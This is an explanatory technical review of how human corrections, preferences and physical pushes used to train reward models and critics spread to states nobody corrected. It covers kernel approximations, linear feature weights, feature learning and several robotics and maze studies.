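# Do Learned Rewards Carry Human Corrections to States Nobody Corrected?

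## What a correction is, and how it can reach states nobody corrected

In learning from corrections, a person steps in when a robot, driving system or language model goes wrong, and the training uses what the person did. Suppose a self-driving car on a mountain road drifts towards the outer edge of a left-hand bend. The person in the driver's seat takes the wheel, steers back to the middle of the lane, holds that line until the road straightens, and lets go. There is another bend three kilometres further on, where nobody has ever touched the wheel. Training on the first bend changes the numbers the system uses to rate situations. The question is whether it also changes the rating of the second bend, and whether that change is in the right direction.

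### Reward, value and policy at one bend

A state is the car's situation at one moment: its position, its speed, the camera image. The reward R(s) is a number for how good that moment is in itself, say 1 for every tenth of a second in the lane and −100 for a wheel over the edge. Value takes in the future as well. In the standard definitions, which Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, restate, the return from time t is

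$$G(s_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t} R(s_k),$$

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value V(s) is the return to expect from s onwards. It depends on the policy, the rule by which the car chooses its steering. A reward model is a learned estimate of R. A value function, or critic, is a learned estimate of V, or of Q(s,a), the same quantity for a state and an action together.

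Two seconds before the bend, the car is in its lane on a straight road, so the reward is high. But the value is low if the car is going too fast for the bend.

A trainer who wants the corrected line through the bend to count for more could raise either its reward or its value, with different results. Suppose γ is 0.9, the corrected line has a reward of 0, and it leads to a state with a value of 5. Its value should then be 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Raising the reward by 1 raises this to 5.5. The increase lasts, and the values of the states that lead into the bend rise too. If the trainer instead writes 5.5 into the critic and leaves the reward unchanged, ordinary temporal-difference (TD) learning will undo the change, because each TD update moves V(s) towards R(s) + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state, and that target is still 4.5. Raising the reward has a risk, though, because the car receives it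 at every time step it spends on the line. A car that could park there would collect an extra 1 per step forever, which adds up to 10 at this discount.

The intervention is the moment when the person takes the wheel, and the correction is the steering that follows. A person can also intervene without correcting. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies an emergency stop, where the expert halts the system without having to show it a better action, and models the probability of intervention for each state-action pair. The paper's experiments also allow for slow human reactions. A driver travelling at 20 metres per second who needs half a second to react intervenes in a state ten metres beyond the one that caused the alarm.

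Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, divide the record of a correction into what the robot had already done, what it had planned but never carried out, and the path the person supplied instead. The bend is then an intervened state, meaning that the data include direct human evidence about it. The straight road before it and the next bend are both non-intervened states, but the person watched the car drive the straight road and didn't correct it, while nobody has seen the car take the next bend. Researchers differ on how much to infer when a person watches and doesn't intervene. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, treats it as implicit approval, whereas *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) warns that where operators intervene also reflects their habits and attention.

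### What counts as a neighbour

We naturally expect a correction to carry over to "nearby" states, which can mean at least three things. States may be close in input, so that their camera images (or the network's internal encodings of them) nearly match. They may be close in time, a few steps apart on the same drive. Or they may be similar in the features that matter for the task, such as curvature, speed, grip and distance from the edge.

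A bend looks almost the same in an image whether it is dry or covered in black ice, but the safe speed is very different. A forest bend at dusk looks nothing like a motorway ramp at noon, but the two may need the same steering if their radius and grip are the same. At a tunnel mouth, two consecutive frames have little in common as images. A car with all its wheels on the road can have one in the air a tenth of a second later.

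Task features are what people usually have in mind when they hope that a correction will generalise, and they are also the hardest to define, because they depend on what the person wanted. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to pack a bag for an art class from demonstrations with a paintbrush. The nearest new object is a dish scrubber by looks and a toothbrush by name. It is molding clay if the intention is "pack art supplies", but if the intention is "set aside painting supplies", the clay is irrelevant and watercolour belongs with the brush. The demonstrations alone may not show which intention is right. A person who keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop may mean that liquids should stay away from electronics, but a reward model that learns "avoid laptops" can fit the same demonstrations.

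Their remedy leaves the reward model unchanged. A language model infers the human's intention and matches each object in a new scene to the training object that plays the same role. The reward model then scores the scene as if it contained the training object. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, this worked better than matching objects by image or by wording. The result supports the claim that task similarity and input similarity differ in practice. It is weaker evidence that learned rewards generalize to new states on their own, because a separate language model did the matching and the human input was demonstrations rather than corrections.

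### Three routes from a corrected state to an uncorrected one

A correction can alter scores at non-intervened states in three ways, and each follows its own sense of neighbourhood.

The learned reward generalises because it uses the same parameters to score every state. Adjusting them to fit the first bend also changes the score of the next bend, even if nobody intended that. The scores that change most are those of states whose inputs the network encodes similarly.

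In value backup, TD learning sets a state's value from the value of the next state, so evidence about the bend moves back, step by step, to the road that leads there. A plain reward model has no mechanism for passing evidence from later states to earlier ones.

Relabelling is the designer's decision to apply a human label to states the human never labelled. Wang and Fitzgerald do this for the seconds before an intervention. One of their rules assumes that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in, so that every time step is better than the one after it. If the robot is recorded ten times a second and the person intervenes after ten seconds, this rule produces about a hundred preference pairs (statements that one behaviour is better than another), none of which the person made. An alternative rule allows the behaviour to improve up to some hidden peak and then get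 worse, and an iterative procedure estimates where the peak was. On the mountain road, the two rules give different rankings for the straight stretch before the bend, where the driving may have been good.

Wang and Fitzgerald call their learned function a value function, but by the definitions above it is closer to a reward model, because it is trained on preference pairs to score each moment and the training does not add up future reward.

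### How one gradient step moves other scores

Generalisation is the route with a compact formula. Let f(x) be the learned score of state x, with parameters θ, and let the correction set a target y for that score. Training on the squared error ½(y − f(x))² takes a step of size η:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,(y - f(x))\,\nabla_\theta f(x).$$

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much each parameter affects the score at x. At any other state x′ the same change of parameters moves the score, to a first approximation, by

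$$\Delta f(x') \approx \eta\,(y - f(x))\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The change in the score at x′ is the error at x times K, the overlap of the two gradients. K is large if the two scores depend on the same parameters in the same way. In a lookup table with a separate entry for every state, K is zero between different states, so a correction changes only the score of the state where the person made it. K can also be negative, and then raising the score at the first bend lowers it at the second. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) derives the same relation for continuous training.

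Suppose the kernel is Gaussian with width 1, K = exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between x and another state, and a correction raises the score at x by exactly 1. The other state's score then rises by 0.88 at distance 0.5, 0.61 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.01 at distance 3. If the states around x also deserve higher scores, one correction achieves what would otherwise take many.

If distance is measured in metres across the road and the cliff edge is half a metre from the line the person steered, the score at the edge still rises by 0.88, but here the increase is an error. The formula includes distance but not the drop, so a point half a metre from the line gains the same amount whether it is towards safety or towards the valley.

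Each way to repair this has a drawback. A kernel of width 0.2 cuts the rise at the edge to 0.04, but it cuts the rise on the safe side to the same value, so the correction covers little more than the line itself. A second human label could fix the score at the edge to 0. If all scores start at 0 and training fits both labels exactly, the edge gets the right score, but the score half a metre to the safe side rises to 1.57, above that of the line the person chose. Better features would help most. An input that changes sharply at the edge would put the two states far apart in the model's input space, but someone would have to know in advance that the edge matters.

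For a preference pair, the usual training loss raises the preferred item's score and lowers the rejected one's, so the score at x′ changes in proportion to K(x′, preferred) − K(x′, rejected). When the two items are alike, the terms nearly cancel. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) identifies this effect in reward models for language models, where two answers with similar internal representations produce only a weak update even if one is right and the other wrong. Corrections often produce similar pairs, since a person tends to adjust what the system was about to do. With the Gaussian kernel, a preferred line at 0 metres and a rejected line at 0.5 metres, a unit-sized step raises the preferred line's score by only 0.12. The score rises by 0.28 one metre from the preferred line, on the side away from the rejected one, and the largest change falls outside the pair the person compared.

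### How far real networks follow the formula

A Gaussian kernel is a convenient simplification. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) named K for neural networks and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In networks of ordinary size, K changes with the parameters during training and depends on their random initial values, which is why *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it an unwieldy object. Nobody can determine the neighbours of a bend from the network's architecture.

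Still, the overlap often matches what looks similar to a person. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) trained a classifier of handwritten digits and examined how one deliberately large training step on an image of a 4 changed its predictions for other images. The predictions for an image of a 0 hardly changed. For an image of a 9, which looks more like a 4, they changed more, and the predicted probability that it was a 4 rose. As in the cliff edge example, the input that looked most similar was affected most, and in the wrong direction. Ren also found that the ranking of which digits affect which stayed fairly stable through most of training, although some strongly linked pairs, such as 6 and 7, have no obvious resemblance. These results come from a classifier, and a reward model may sort its inputs quite differently.

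Bengio and colleagues trained critics on three Atari games and measured how an update at one moment changed the TD error at moments up to 30 steps before and after it. When they trained the network by regression on fixed targets, an update also helped at nearby moments, mostly within ten steps. Under Q-learning, a TD method that assumes the best available next action, the effect was more than ten times smaller and dropped off faster, and with some optimisers it was slightly harmful. Generalisation was this weak even though consecutive frames of a game look much alike. Bengio and colleagues suspect that the moving targets of TD learning push networks towards memorising single states. No human corrected anything in these games, but the result is a reason not to assume that a critic will spread a correction to the neighbouring seconds by itself.

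*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) calls generalisation between states "interference" and notes that too much of it can make training unstable. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) derived a condition that guarantees Q-learning with a fixed kernel will converge. When γ is 0.99, a state-action pair's overlaps with all the others, weighted by how often each occurs in the data, can total at most about 0.5% of its overlap with itself. A neighbour at 88% is far above that limit. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive, and it is sufficient rather than necessary, so breaking it does not mean that training will fail.

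Their account of how failure arises fits the mountain road well. The data hold no examples from beyond the edge, because nobody drives there. Only generalisation changes the scores in that region, and no observation corrects them. If generalisation raises those scores, value backup passes the excess on to states from which the car could reach the edge. Generalisation from those states then raises the scores beyond the edge further, and the error can keep growing. A reward model without backup would keep the original mistake but would not amplify it this way.

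### What would count as evidence

Direct evidence that a correction spread correctly requires a true reward to compare with. An experimenter can record the learned scores at a set of states where nobody intervened, train on the correction, then record the scores again and check whether they moved closer to the true reward. If training uses only preference pairs, the experimenter has to compare differences in score between states, because adding the same constant to every score changes no preference.

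The before-and-after comparison takes little computation. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that measuring the actual change at stored transitions takes one forward pass through the network for each, whereas gradient overlap also takes a backward pass and only approximates the change. Researchers lack the true reward because nobody can read it out of a person, but they can get around this with simulation. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) generates preferences from reward functions that the experimenters chose, some linear and some random neural networks, so it can report the squared error of the learned reward. It measures this error after training on a whole dataset, so it doesn't show what any single judgement contributed.

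Sometimes a reward model can be tested by knowing only which way its score should move. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) changes the final answer of a solved mathematics problem from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, and counts how often the reward model's score moves in the right direction. The paper calls these edits interventions, but nobody takes over from a running system, and the model does not learn between scoring the original and the edited answer. The same test would work for a correction at a bend, which should never raise the score for going over the edge.

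Most studies of interventions offer indirect evidence: the system succeeds more often, or people step in less. Both results are useful, but both can happen without the correction spreading correctly to other states. The car may have learned to copy the person's steering at that one bend, it may have become slower everywhere, or the supervisor may be tired. *Q-OIL* (2026) ranks six learning algorithms by final task success and shows that a simulated supervisor, who steps in when recent progress stalls, gives exactly the same ranking as supervision by real people. The ranking helps in choosing an algorithm, but it doesn't measure how the scores changed in states the supervisor left alone.

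Wang and Fitzgerald say that a person's own valuation can't be observed, so they test their learned scores on two substitute tasks, using 876 corrections that 120 people gave to a robot arm. One task is to infer where the person wanted the object to go, and the other is to predict how many seconds remain before the person intervenes. Step-by-step preferences for the corrected path over the planned one worked best among the single rules for inferring the goal. Relabelling the seconds before the intervention worked best for predicting its timing, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds under the best weighting of the training data. Predictions from the relabelled scores got worse when the researchers shuffled the scores in time, but held up for participants whose corrections were not in the training data.

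The relabelled scores do carry information about when people step in, but it is harder to tell whether they are right about the states in between. Training had fitted the goal scores to the known goals, so success there partly reflects that fit. Preferences between adjacent time steps did better than preferences between all earlier and later steps, which Wang and Fitzgerald take as a sign that timing is more informative about local changes than about a complete ordering. This comparison is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if each step is better than the next, the complete ordering follows, and the two labelling rules differ only in how much weight they put on distant pairs. A scoring function could do well on both tasks and still rate the first quiet seconds of a drive too high because they came first.

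## Rewards built from named features, corrected by pushing the robot

For one kind of reward model, anyone with a pencil can work out what a correction does to the states nobody touched. The designer lists a few features of the scene, such as a cup's height above the table or its distance from a laptop, and the reward is their weighted sum:

$$r(x) = \theta_1\phi_1(x) + \dots + \theta_N\phi_N(x).$$

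The designer fixes the features φ in advance, and the robot learns only the weights θ.

People correct the robot arm here by pushing it. Most arms that work near people use impedance control, which makes the arm yield to a push like a spring and return to its planned path when the person lets go. In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan proposed treating a push instead as evidence that the reward's feature weights are wrong. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues set out the full method and tested it with people in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021).

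### From one push to new weights

The robot has planned a path ξ_r from start to goal. A push acts on the arm at one moment, so the robot first has to guess which path the person wanted. It bends the plan at that point and, more gently, on either side of it, keeping both ends where they were. Call the bent path ξ_h. The robot then adds up each feature over all the time steps of each path, which gives the totals Φ, and shifts the weights by the difference:

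$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big),$$

where α is the step size. Finally it plans a new path under the new weights.

Losey and colleagues derive this rule from the assumption that people push towards paths they would rate higher, while sparing themselves effort. The new weights widen the gap in reward between the bent path and the planned one as far as a penalty on large changes allows. The derivation takes several shortcuts to run in real time, but they seem to cost little. In a small simulation the rule had a normalised regret of 0.62, against 0.55 for a fuller solution that is too slow for a real arm. (Regret is how far a path falls short of the best possible path under the true reward.)

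Suppose the cup's height, summed over the planned path, is 10, and a downward push changes the path so that the total is 6. With a step size of 0.1, the height weight falls by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. This lowers the score of every state with the cup at height 5 by 2.0 and every state with the cup at height 1 by 0.4, including states in a kitchen the robot has never entered. Because the higher position loses 1.6 more than the lower one, the next plan will keep the cup lower wherever the robot goes.

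This method carries corrections to other states through generalisation. The kernel formula for the change in another state's score is approximate for neural networks but exact for a linear reward. Neighbouring states are those with similar features, so the cup's position in the room matters only if the designer has listed a feature that depends on it. The method also involves some relabelling, because the smoothing formula determines how far a push at one moment changes the path before and after it.

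Losey and colleagues illustrate the spread with a point robot passing two obstacles. When a person pushes the robot away from the first obstacle, the replanned path also moves away from the second. They write that a robot corrected to move closer to one table will likewise move closer to another. Both examples are illustrations, not measurements. The spread is right only if the person wants the same thing in both places. Someone who pushes the cup down over a bare table may want it higher over a table with a vase on it, and a single weight on height can't represent both preferences.

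One simulation separates the effect of learning a reward from the effect of bending the robot's path. A simulated person wanted the cup kept out of the air above a laptop. One robot adopted each bent path as its new plan. The other used the same bent paths to update its reward weights, and after four corrections it avoided the laptop without help. The first robot needed more corrections and more force.

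In the first of two user studies, ten people corrected a seven-joint arm that carried a cup at an angle that would spill it, too high, or over a laptop. Compared with impedance control, learning from pushes reduced the force people applied, the time they spent pushing and the task error (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, people rated the learning robot's understanding of the task at 5.1 and the impedance-controlled robot's at 1.7, but they didn't find the learning robot any more predictable.

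But the robot had only one weight to learn in each task. The experimenters had also chosen the true reward, built it from a feature the robot already had, and shown participants the path they should aim for. The study is good evidence that people new to a robot can set a weight by pushing the robot. It doesn't show whether the features a designer would list can capture what people themselves want.

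### When one push moves several features

A person pushing a seven-joint arm rarely changes only one feature. If the downward push in the example also tips the cup and raises the tilt total by 2, the tilt weight goes up by 0.2, and the robot then gives tilted cups a higher reward everywhere. This unintended change carries over to other states as exactly as the intended one does, and the person has to push again to undo it.

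In 2018 Bajcsy and her co-authors responded by updating only the weight of the feature that changed most at each time step, a rule Losey and colleagues also test. Height changed by 4 and tilt by 2, so the tilt weight stays the same. The rule needs comparable units. If the designer measured tilt in degrees, a slight tip of the cup could outweigh a large change in height, so Losey and colleagues scale all features to the same sensitivity. People can still correct several features in one task, because the choice is made again at every time step.

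In simulation, a person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body while lowering it had to correct the robot for an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. When the simulated person pushed precisely, the two rules behaved identically.

Twelve people then tried both rules on the real arm. In one task only the weight on height was wrong, and in the other the weights on height and cup angle were both wrong. Losey and colleagues compared the final weights with the true ones. In a linear model the weights determine the score of every state, so this study comes closer to direct evidence about states nobody corrected.

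Updating one feature at a time brought the weights closer to their true values when both weights were wrong (p < 0.0001). When only the height weight was wrong, overall alignment did not differ significantly. In that case, the path planned from the final weights held the cup at a better angle but a worse height, so the rule protected the correct weight but corrected the wrong one somewhat less well. In both tasks, people's pushes moved the weights in the wrong direction less often under the one-at-a-time rule.

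Yet the paths the arm followed during the study showed no overall difference in regret between the two rules, and people spent about as much time and force on each. This is probably because a person with a hand on the arm can keep it on course whatever its reward model has learned. Someone who judged the rules by performance during the task would have missed the difference in the learned rewards.

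Both rules treat each push as a separate piece of evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead infers the weights from the whole ordered series of pushes. That would suit a person who lowers the arm first and straightens the cup afterwards.

### When the robot lacks the feature

Choosing which feature to update doesn't help if the robot lacks the feature the person cares about. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot's features include distance to the table but not distance to people. Her push happens to bring the arm nearer the table, so the robot learns to carry things low in every room and learns nothing about keeping away from people.

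Their remedy is to ask whether the push was a sensible way to change the features the robot knows. The robot computes u*, the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2)},$$

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. Simplify the push to a force in two dimensions, so that k is 2, and suppose that only its downward part affects the height. A push of 3 units sideways and 1 down has a squared size of 10, while 1 unit straight down would have lowered the arm just as much. So β̂ is 2/(2 × 9), or about 0.11. For a push of 0.3 sideways and 1 down, it is about 11. A low value suggests that the person wanted something other than a change in height.

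The robot converts β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push, based on pushes for which the researchers knew whether the features did. When that probability is low, the robot changes the weights less. If the update shrank to a tenth of its size, the height weight in the earlier example would fall by 0.04 instead of 0.4, and the reward for a state at height 5 would fall by 0.2 instead of 2.0.

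To get those labelled pushes, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people each correct an assigned feature with a single push while the robot moved. The researchers then added features to the robot's list or removed them, so that the same recorded push could count as explained or unexplained. Explained pushes had significantly higher β̂ values (p = 0.0017), and unexplained ones had values close to zero. In a user study, also with 12 people, the cautious rule led to lower regret than the ordinary rule when the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, there was no detectable difference between the two rules. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious rule.

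The rule makes the robot less likely to generalize a correction wrongly, but it can't make the robot generalize it correctly. If the robot ignores the woman's push, it won't start carrying things low, but it will come just as close to her next time.

A harder problem arises when a known feature happens to change along with the missing one. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports the same user study again and adds tests on full demonstrations, in which 12 people guided the arm through a whole task. They were asked to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that. From one starting position, some of their paths also stayed clear of a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for. When given one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence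 that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took the shortest route around their own bodies, and for those paths its confidence was rightly low.

The person taught the robot with demonstrations here, but pushes could lead to the same mistake. The mistake affects how the robot behaves in states nobody corrected, because the two explanations agree in the scene where the person taught the robot but lead to different behavior when somebody moves the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect that a more expressive model, such as one with a longer list of features, would make such mistakes harder to detect because it has more ways to explain an input wrongly.

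A correctly named feature can still have the wrong formula. The robot's table feature added up the distance to the table over the whole path, so the best path under it immediately lowers the cup to just above the table and keeps it there. Most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot treated a single demonstration of this kind as noise, although all 12 together indicated the correct weight.

### Teaching a new feature

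If the feature is missing, the person can try to teach it. Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), which Bobu, Wiggert, Tomlin and Dragan published in 2021, learns features from demonstrations called feature traces. To teach the robot to avoid the space above a laptop, a person several times places the arm over the laptop and moves it away. A neural network learns a feature that starts at a similar value on every trace, falls steadily, and ends at a similar value. The new feature then gets a weight like any other. The same weight still applies in every state, but the feature's value at an unseen state depends on how the network generalises.

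Moving the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the cup beside the laptop and from the edge of the table, and a network could fit the traces using the distance to any of the three. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that the person correct the scene instead of the robot's motion. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, nothing else can explain the edit.

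FERRET learns features from traces of either kind. Its most consistent version, the relational model, takes as input the arm's position relative to each object, along with the object's type and properties such as whether a cup is open. Moving the laptop left therefore changes the relative position in the same way as moving the arm right. Another version, a graph network, learns the relations between objects rather than taking them as input.

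Ngui and colleagues tested the models in three scenarios, with five random seeds for each number of traces. They made all the traces themselves. Their measurements are unusually direct, though, because the researchers compared the learned feature with the true one across the space the arm can reach, most of which no trace had passed through.

Every model could learn the feature from robot traces when there was only a laptop to avoid, but none could when a cup stood next to the laptop. They all gave high values to the area where both objects had originally stood instead of to the laptop. When the traces came from moving the laptop, the relational model learned something close to the true feature. The graph networks marked too wide an area, and FERL failed to connect the feature with the laptop because its inputs hold too little information about the scene.

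In the last scenario, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. FERL doesn't take object properties as input, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. The graph networks came close to zero error for the closed cup after they were given extra traces marking it as a case of no preference, but someone still had to list "open" as a property beforehand. Ngui and colleagues also leave for later how much weight a feature learned from edits should have, so the experiments show where the robot would avoid the laptop but not how long a detour it would accept.

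### Giving up the list of features

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, do without named features. Their reward model is a set of three small neural networks that score the robot's state directly, and the reward for a path is the sum of the scores along it. They train the networks to make the human's input score higher than the alternatives. For a corrected segment ξ_c and an alternative ξ̂, the model's probability that the correction is better is

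$$P(\xi_c \succ \hat\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi_c)}}{e^{R(\xi_c)} + e^{R(\hat\xi)}}.$$

The probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal and 0.88 with a lead of 2. Training raises this probability for every pair. Demonstrations work the same way, and when a person ranks whole paths, the pairs come from the rankings.

A correction yields pairs that compare the corrected segment with two kinds of alternative. The first is the segment the robot was about to carry out, which the person rejected by pushing. The second is a set of smooth random deformations of the corrected segment, which no person judged. Ranking these below the correction is relabelling, and it assumes that the person got the correction about right. If she pushed the arm only halfway to where she wanted it, some of the deformations are better than her correction, but they will still be labelled as worse in the training data. The deformations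 also lie close to the correction, so the updates they produce are small under the kernel formula.

The method did well with real people. Fifteen participants, five to a task, taught an arm to carry a cup low, to keep away from the user, or to scoop and pour. Each participant gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. Mehta and Losey compared the method with three other methods that use no named features, each given six inputs. It had lower regret than all three on keeping away from the user, and lower than two of them on the other tasks. The study doesn't show how much of this came from the corrections. In a simulation with six inputs, corrections alone did better than demonstrations alone or rankings alone, but all three together did best.

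In a separate simulation, Mehta and Losey tested how much a list of features helps by varying how many of the two relevant features the robot had. Ten simulated people taught a robot arm three tasks, with one demonstration and 19 corrections each. Mehta and Losey gave their networks any available features as extra inputs, and compared them with FERL and with Coactive, a linear learner that assumes its features are complete. FERL also received ten feature traces for each missing feature. The table gives the networks' regret after the last input from the simulated people, relative to the other two methods.

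| Features the robot had | Carry the cup low | Avoid the laptop | Keep the cup upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | No significant difference | Worse than FERL, no significant difference from Coactive | Worse than both |
| Only distance to the goal | Better than FERL, no significant difference from Coactive | Better than both | Better than both |
| Neither | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

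A linear learner with the right features has only a few weights to find, while the networks must first learn which of their inputs matter. When the right features are missing, Coactive attributes every push to the features it has, and more pushes don't help. The networks can fit the push, but their scores don't come from a few weights that anyone could check by hand. Regret depends only on the path the robot finally plans, so these results provide little evidence about the networks' scores in states away from that path.

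## Neural reward models trained on a few human labels

A policy trained on a neural reward model will move toward the states the model scores highest, whether or not a person has ever judged them.

Research on this problem mostly uses preferences and ratings, usually from simulated people, instead of physical corrections. The systems below first learn a reward, then train a separate policy or planner to maximise it, so learning the reward involves no value backup.

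### A hundred preferences in a maze

In *Argumentative Reward Learning*, Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022) trained reward models for an agent that searches a maze for a goal. The true reward rises as the straight-line distance to the goal falls, with a small penalty for bumping into a wall. They generated 100 random paths of 20 steps each, showed a person videos of the paths in pairs, and trained a network to give a higher total reward to the path the person preferred in each pair.

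With 100 preferences, the network overfitted. It gave high rewards for moving down near the start, and the policy trained on it just moved down. Ward and colleagues drew a heat map of the learned reward over the whole maze, including the parts where the person had compared nothing, and it showed that the reward was poorly distributed.

They responded with a form of relabelling that turned 100 human judgements into 4,115 preference pairs. In a maze of width 1, two paths count as similar if they are never more than 0.2 apart at the same time step. The method puts mutually similar paths into groups, making each group as large as possible, and a path may belong to several groups. It then ranks the groups by how often the person preferred a path from one group to a path from another. Path A counts as better than path B if one of A's groups ranks above all of B's groups.

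The table gives the share of test preferences that each reward model predicted correctly, and how far from the goal its policy ended up after 15 minutes of training.

| Training data | Correct on test preferences | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human preferences | 79.8% | 0.97 |
| 4,115 pairs extended from those 100 | 84.7% | 0.69 |
| 200 human preferences | 89.6% | 0.93 |
| 4,115 pairs extended from those 200 | 89.3% | 0.50 |
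| None (policy trained on the true reward) | – | 0.65 |

The distances should be interpreted with care, because the way through a maze can lead away from the goal. But the heat map for the extended 100 preferences also looks more sensible, and the action it favours at each point is more often good. These maps come about as close as anyone has to showing how human judgements spread, although Ward and colleagues judged them by eye and tested only one maze.

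The maze also suits the method because its reward depends almost entirely on position, so paths that stay close together should get similar scores. When Ward and colleagues alternated between collecting preferences and training the policy, extending the preferences made the result worse, with a final distance of 0.97 instead of 0.76. They found this surprising, and note that these runs did not compare the methods on a fixed set of paths.

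Qu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Reward Inference on Graph*, make the same assumption about neighbours explicit: nearby states and actions probably have similar rewards. They start from recordings of simulated robots in which only some state-action pairs have a reward label. Each unlabelled pair receives a weighted average of the rewards of all other pairs, with more weight on closer ones, and the method repeats this until the numbers settle at

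$$R_U = (I - W_{UU})^{-1}\,W_{UL}R_L.$$

Here R_L holds the known rewards and R_U the inferred ones. W_UL holds the weights from labelled to unlabelled pairs, and W_UU holds the weights among the unlabelled pairs.

Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, no inferred reward can be higher than the highest label. A neural network has no such limit. But averaging blurs sharp boundaries. For example, a state tied equally to a label of 1 and a label of −100 gets −49.5, whichever side of the boundary it is on.

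Qu and colleagues used the simulator's own rewards as labels, so they could measure the error of the inferred rewards. The error grew as the share of labelled pairs shrank. Performance also depended heavily on how the method defined "nearby". On a hammering task, the resulting policy scored 4,532 when the method could weight each part of the state and action separately, but 1,034 when it treated the state as one block and the action as another. *MemReward* (2026) passes labels along a similar graph for language-model answers, only 20% of which are labelled.

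### A trap the reward models missed

Passing labels to similar states can't help much if the data contain almost nothing like the state that matters. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) built such a case in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. An agent moves around a square with a goal region towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. It starts in the lower left corner during training, but in the test it starts in the upper right and has to get around the trap. A simulated user labels each move as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model learns to predict these labels.

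Two baseline methods collected labels only for states the agent visited. In one the agent moved at random, and in the other it followed the reward learned so far. In both, the agent rarely reached the trap during training. Their reward models recognised none of the unsafe states, and the agents trained on them failed 75% of the time. The reward models had also learned that moving up and to the right towards the goal was good, and they wrongly extended this to continuing in that direction past the goal.

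The method that Reddy and colleagues propose, ReQueST, asks the user about behaviour that never happened. It first learns from random exploration how the world responds to actions. It then searches for a hypothetical trajectory τ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where p(τ) is how likely the trajectory is under the learned model of the world, and J measures how useful a label would be. There are four versions of J. They favour trajectories on which several reward networks disagree, trajectories with very high predicted reward, trajectories with very low predicted reward, and trajectories unlike anything labelled so far. The user labels the result, the networks train on the new labels, and the search starts again.

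Searching for high predicted reward is particularly useful because it can find the overestimates a policy would exploit. If the network predicts a reward of 5 for a worthless corner of the square, the user can label that corner before any agent goes there.

With these queries, the reward model recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap. ReQueST achieved this by adding labels where there had been few or none, not by making the network better at generalising from distant labels. Asking about randomly chosen positions also worked, but more slowly.

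The experiment also made correct labels easy to get, because Reddy and colleagues set λ to 0, which let the method request a label for any point in the square, and their simulated user labelled every point correctly. In an image-based car-racing game, the best results came from allowing only trajectories that were possible under the learned model. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may find unrealistic scenes hard to judge. The method also needs a model of the dangerous region, and the exploration that trains this model may enter unsafe states.

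### Generalisation that helped by luck

Generalisation to unlabelled states isn't always harmful. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, describes a simplified video game in which a ship fires at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, a hit adds 10 and a bullseye adds 20. The player is a planner that uses a learned model of the game to predict future screens. The model makes mistakes, so some predicted screens could never occur in the real game.

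One version of the planner used a hand-written reward that detects the exact explosion a hit produces and is correct on every real screen. Another used a reward learned from real screens as a weighted sum of small pixel patterns, which is simpler than a neural network. The planner often did better with the learned reward. The hand-written reward gives nothing for a misshapen explosion, whereas the learned reward could still respond to the parts that looked right.

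Talvitie calls this benefit coincidental, because training on real screens gives no guidance about screens that only a faulty model produces. When Talvitie restricted the model so it could not draw explosions properly, the reward learned from real screens led to poor play. Talvitie then relabelled the predicted screens, running the game and the model side by side with the same actions and training the reward to give each predicted screen the points the real game had awarded at that step. With this reward, the planner did about as well as with a perfect model of the game.

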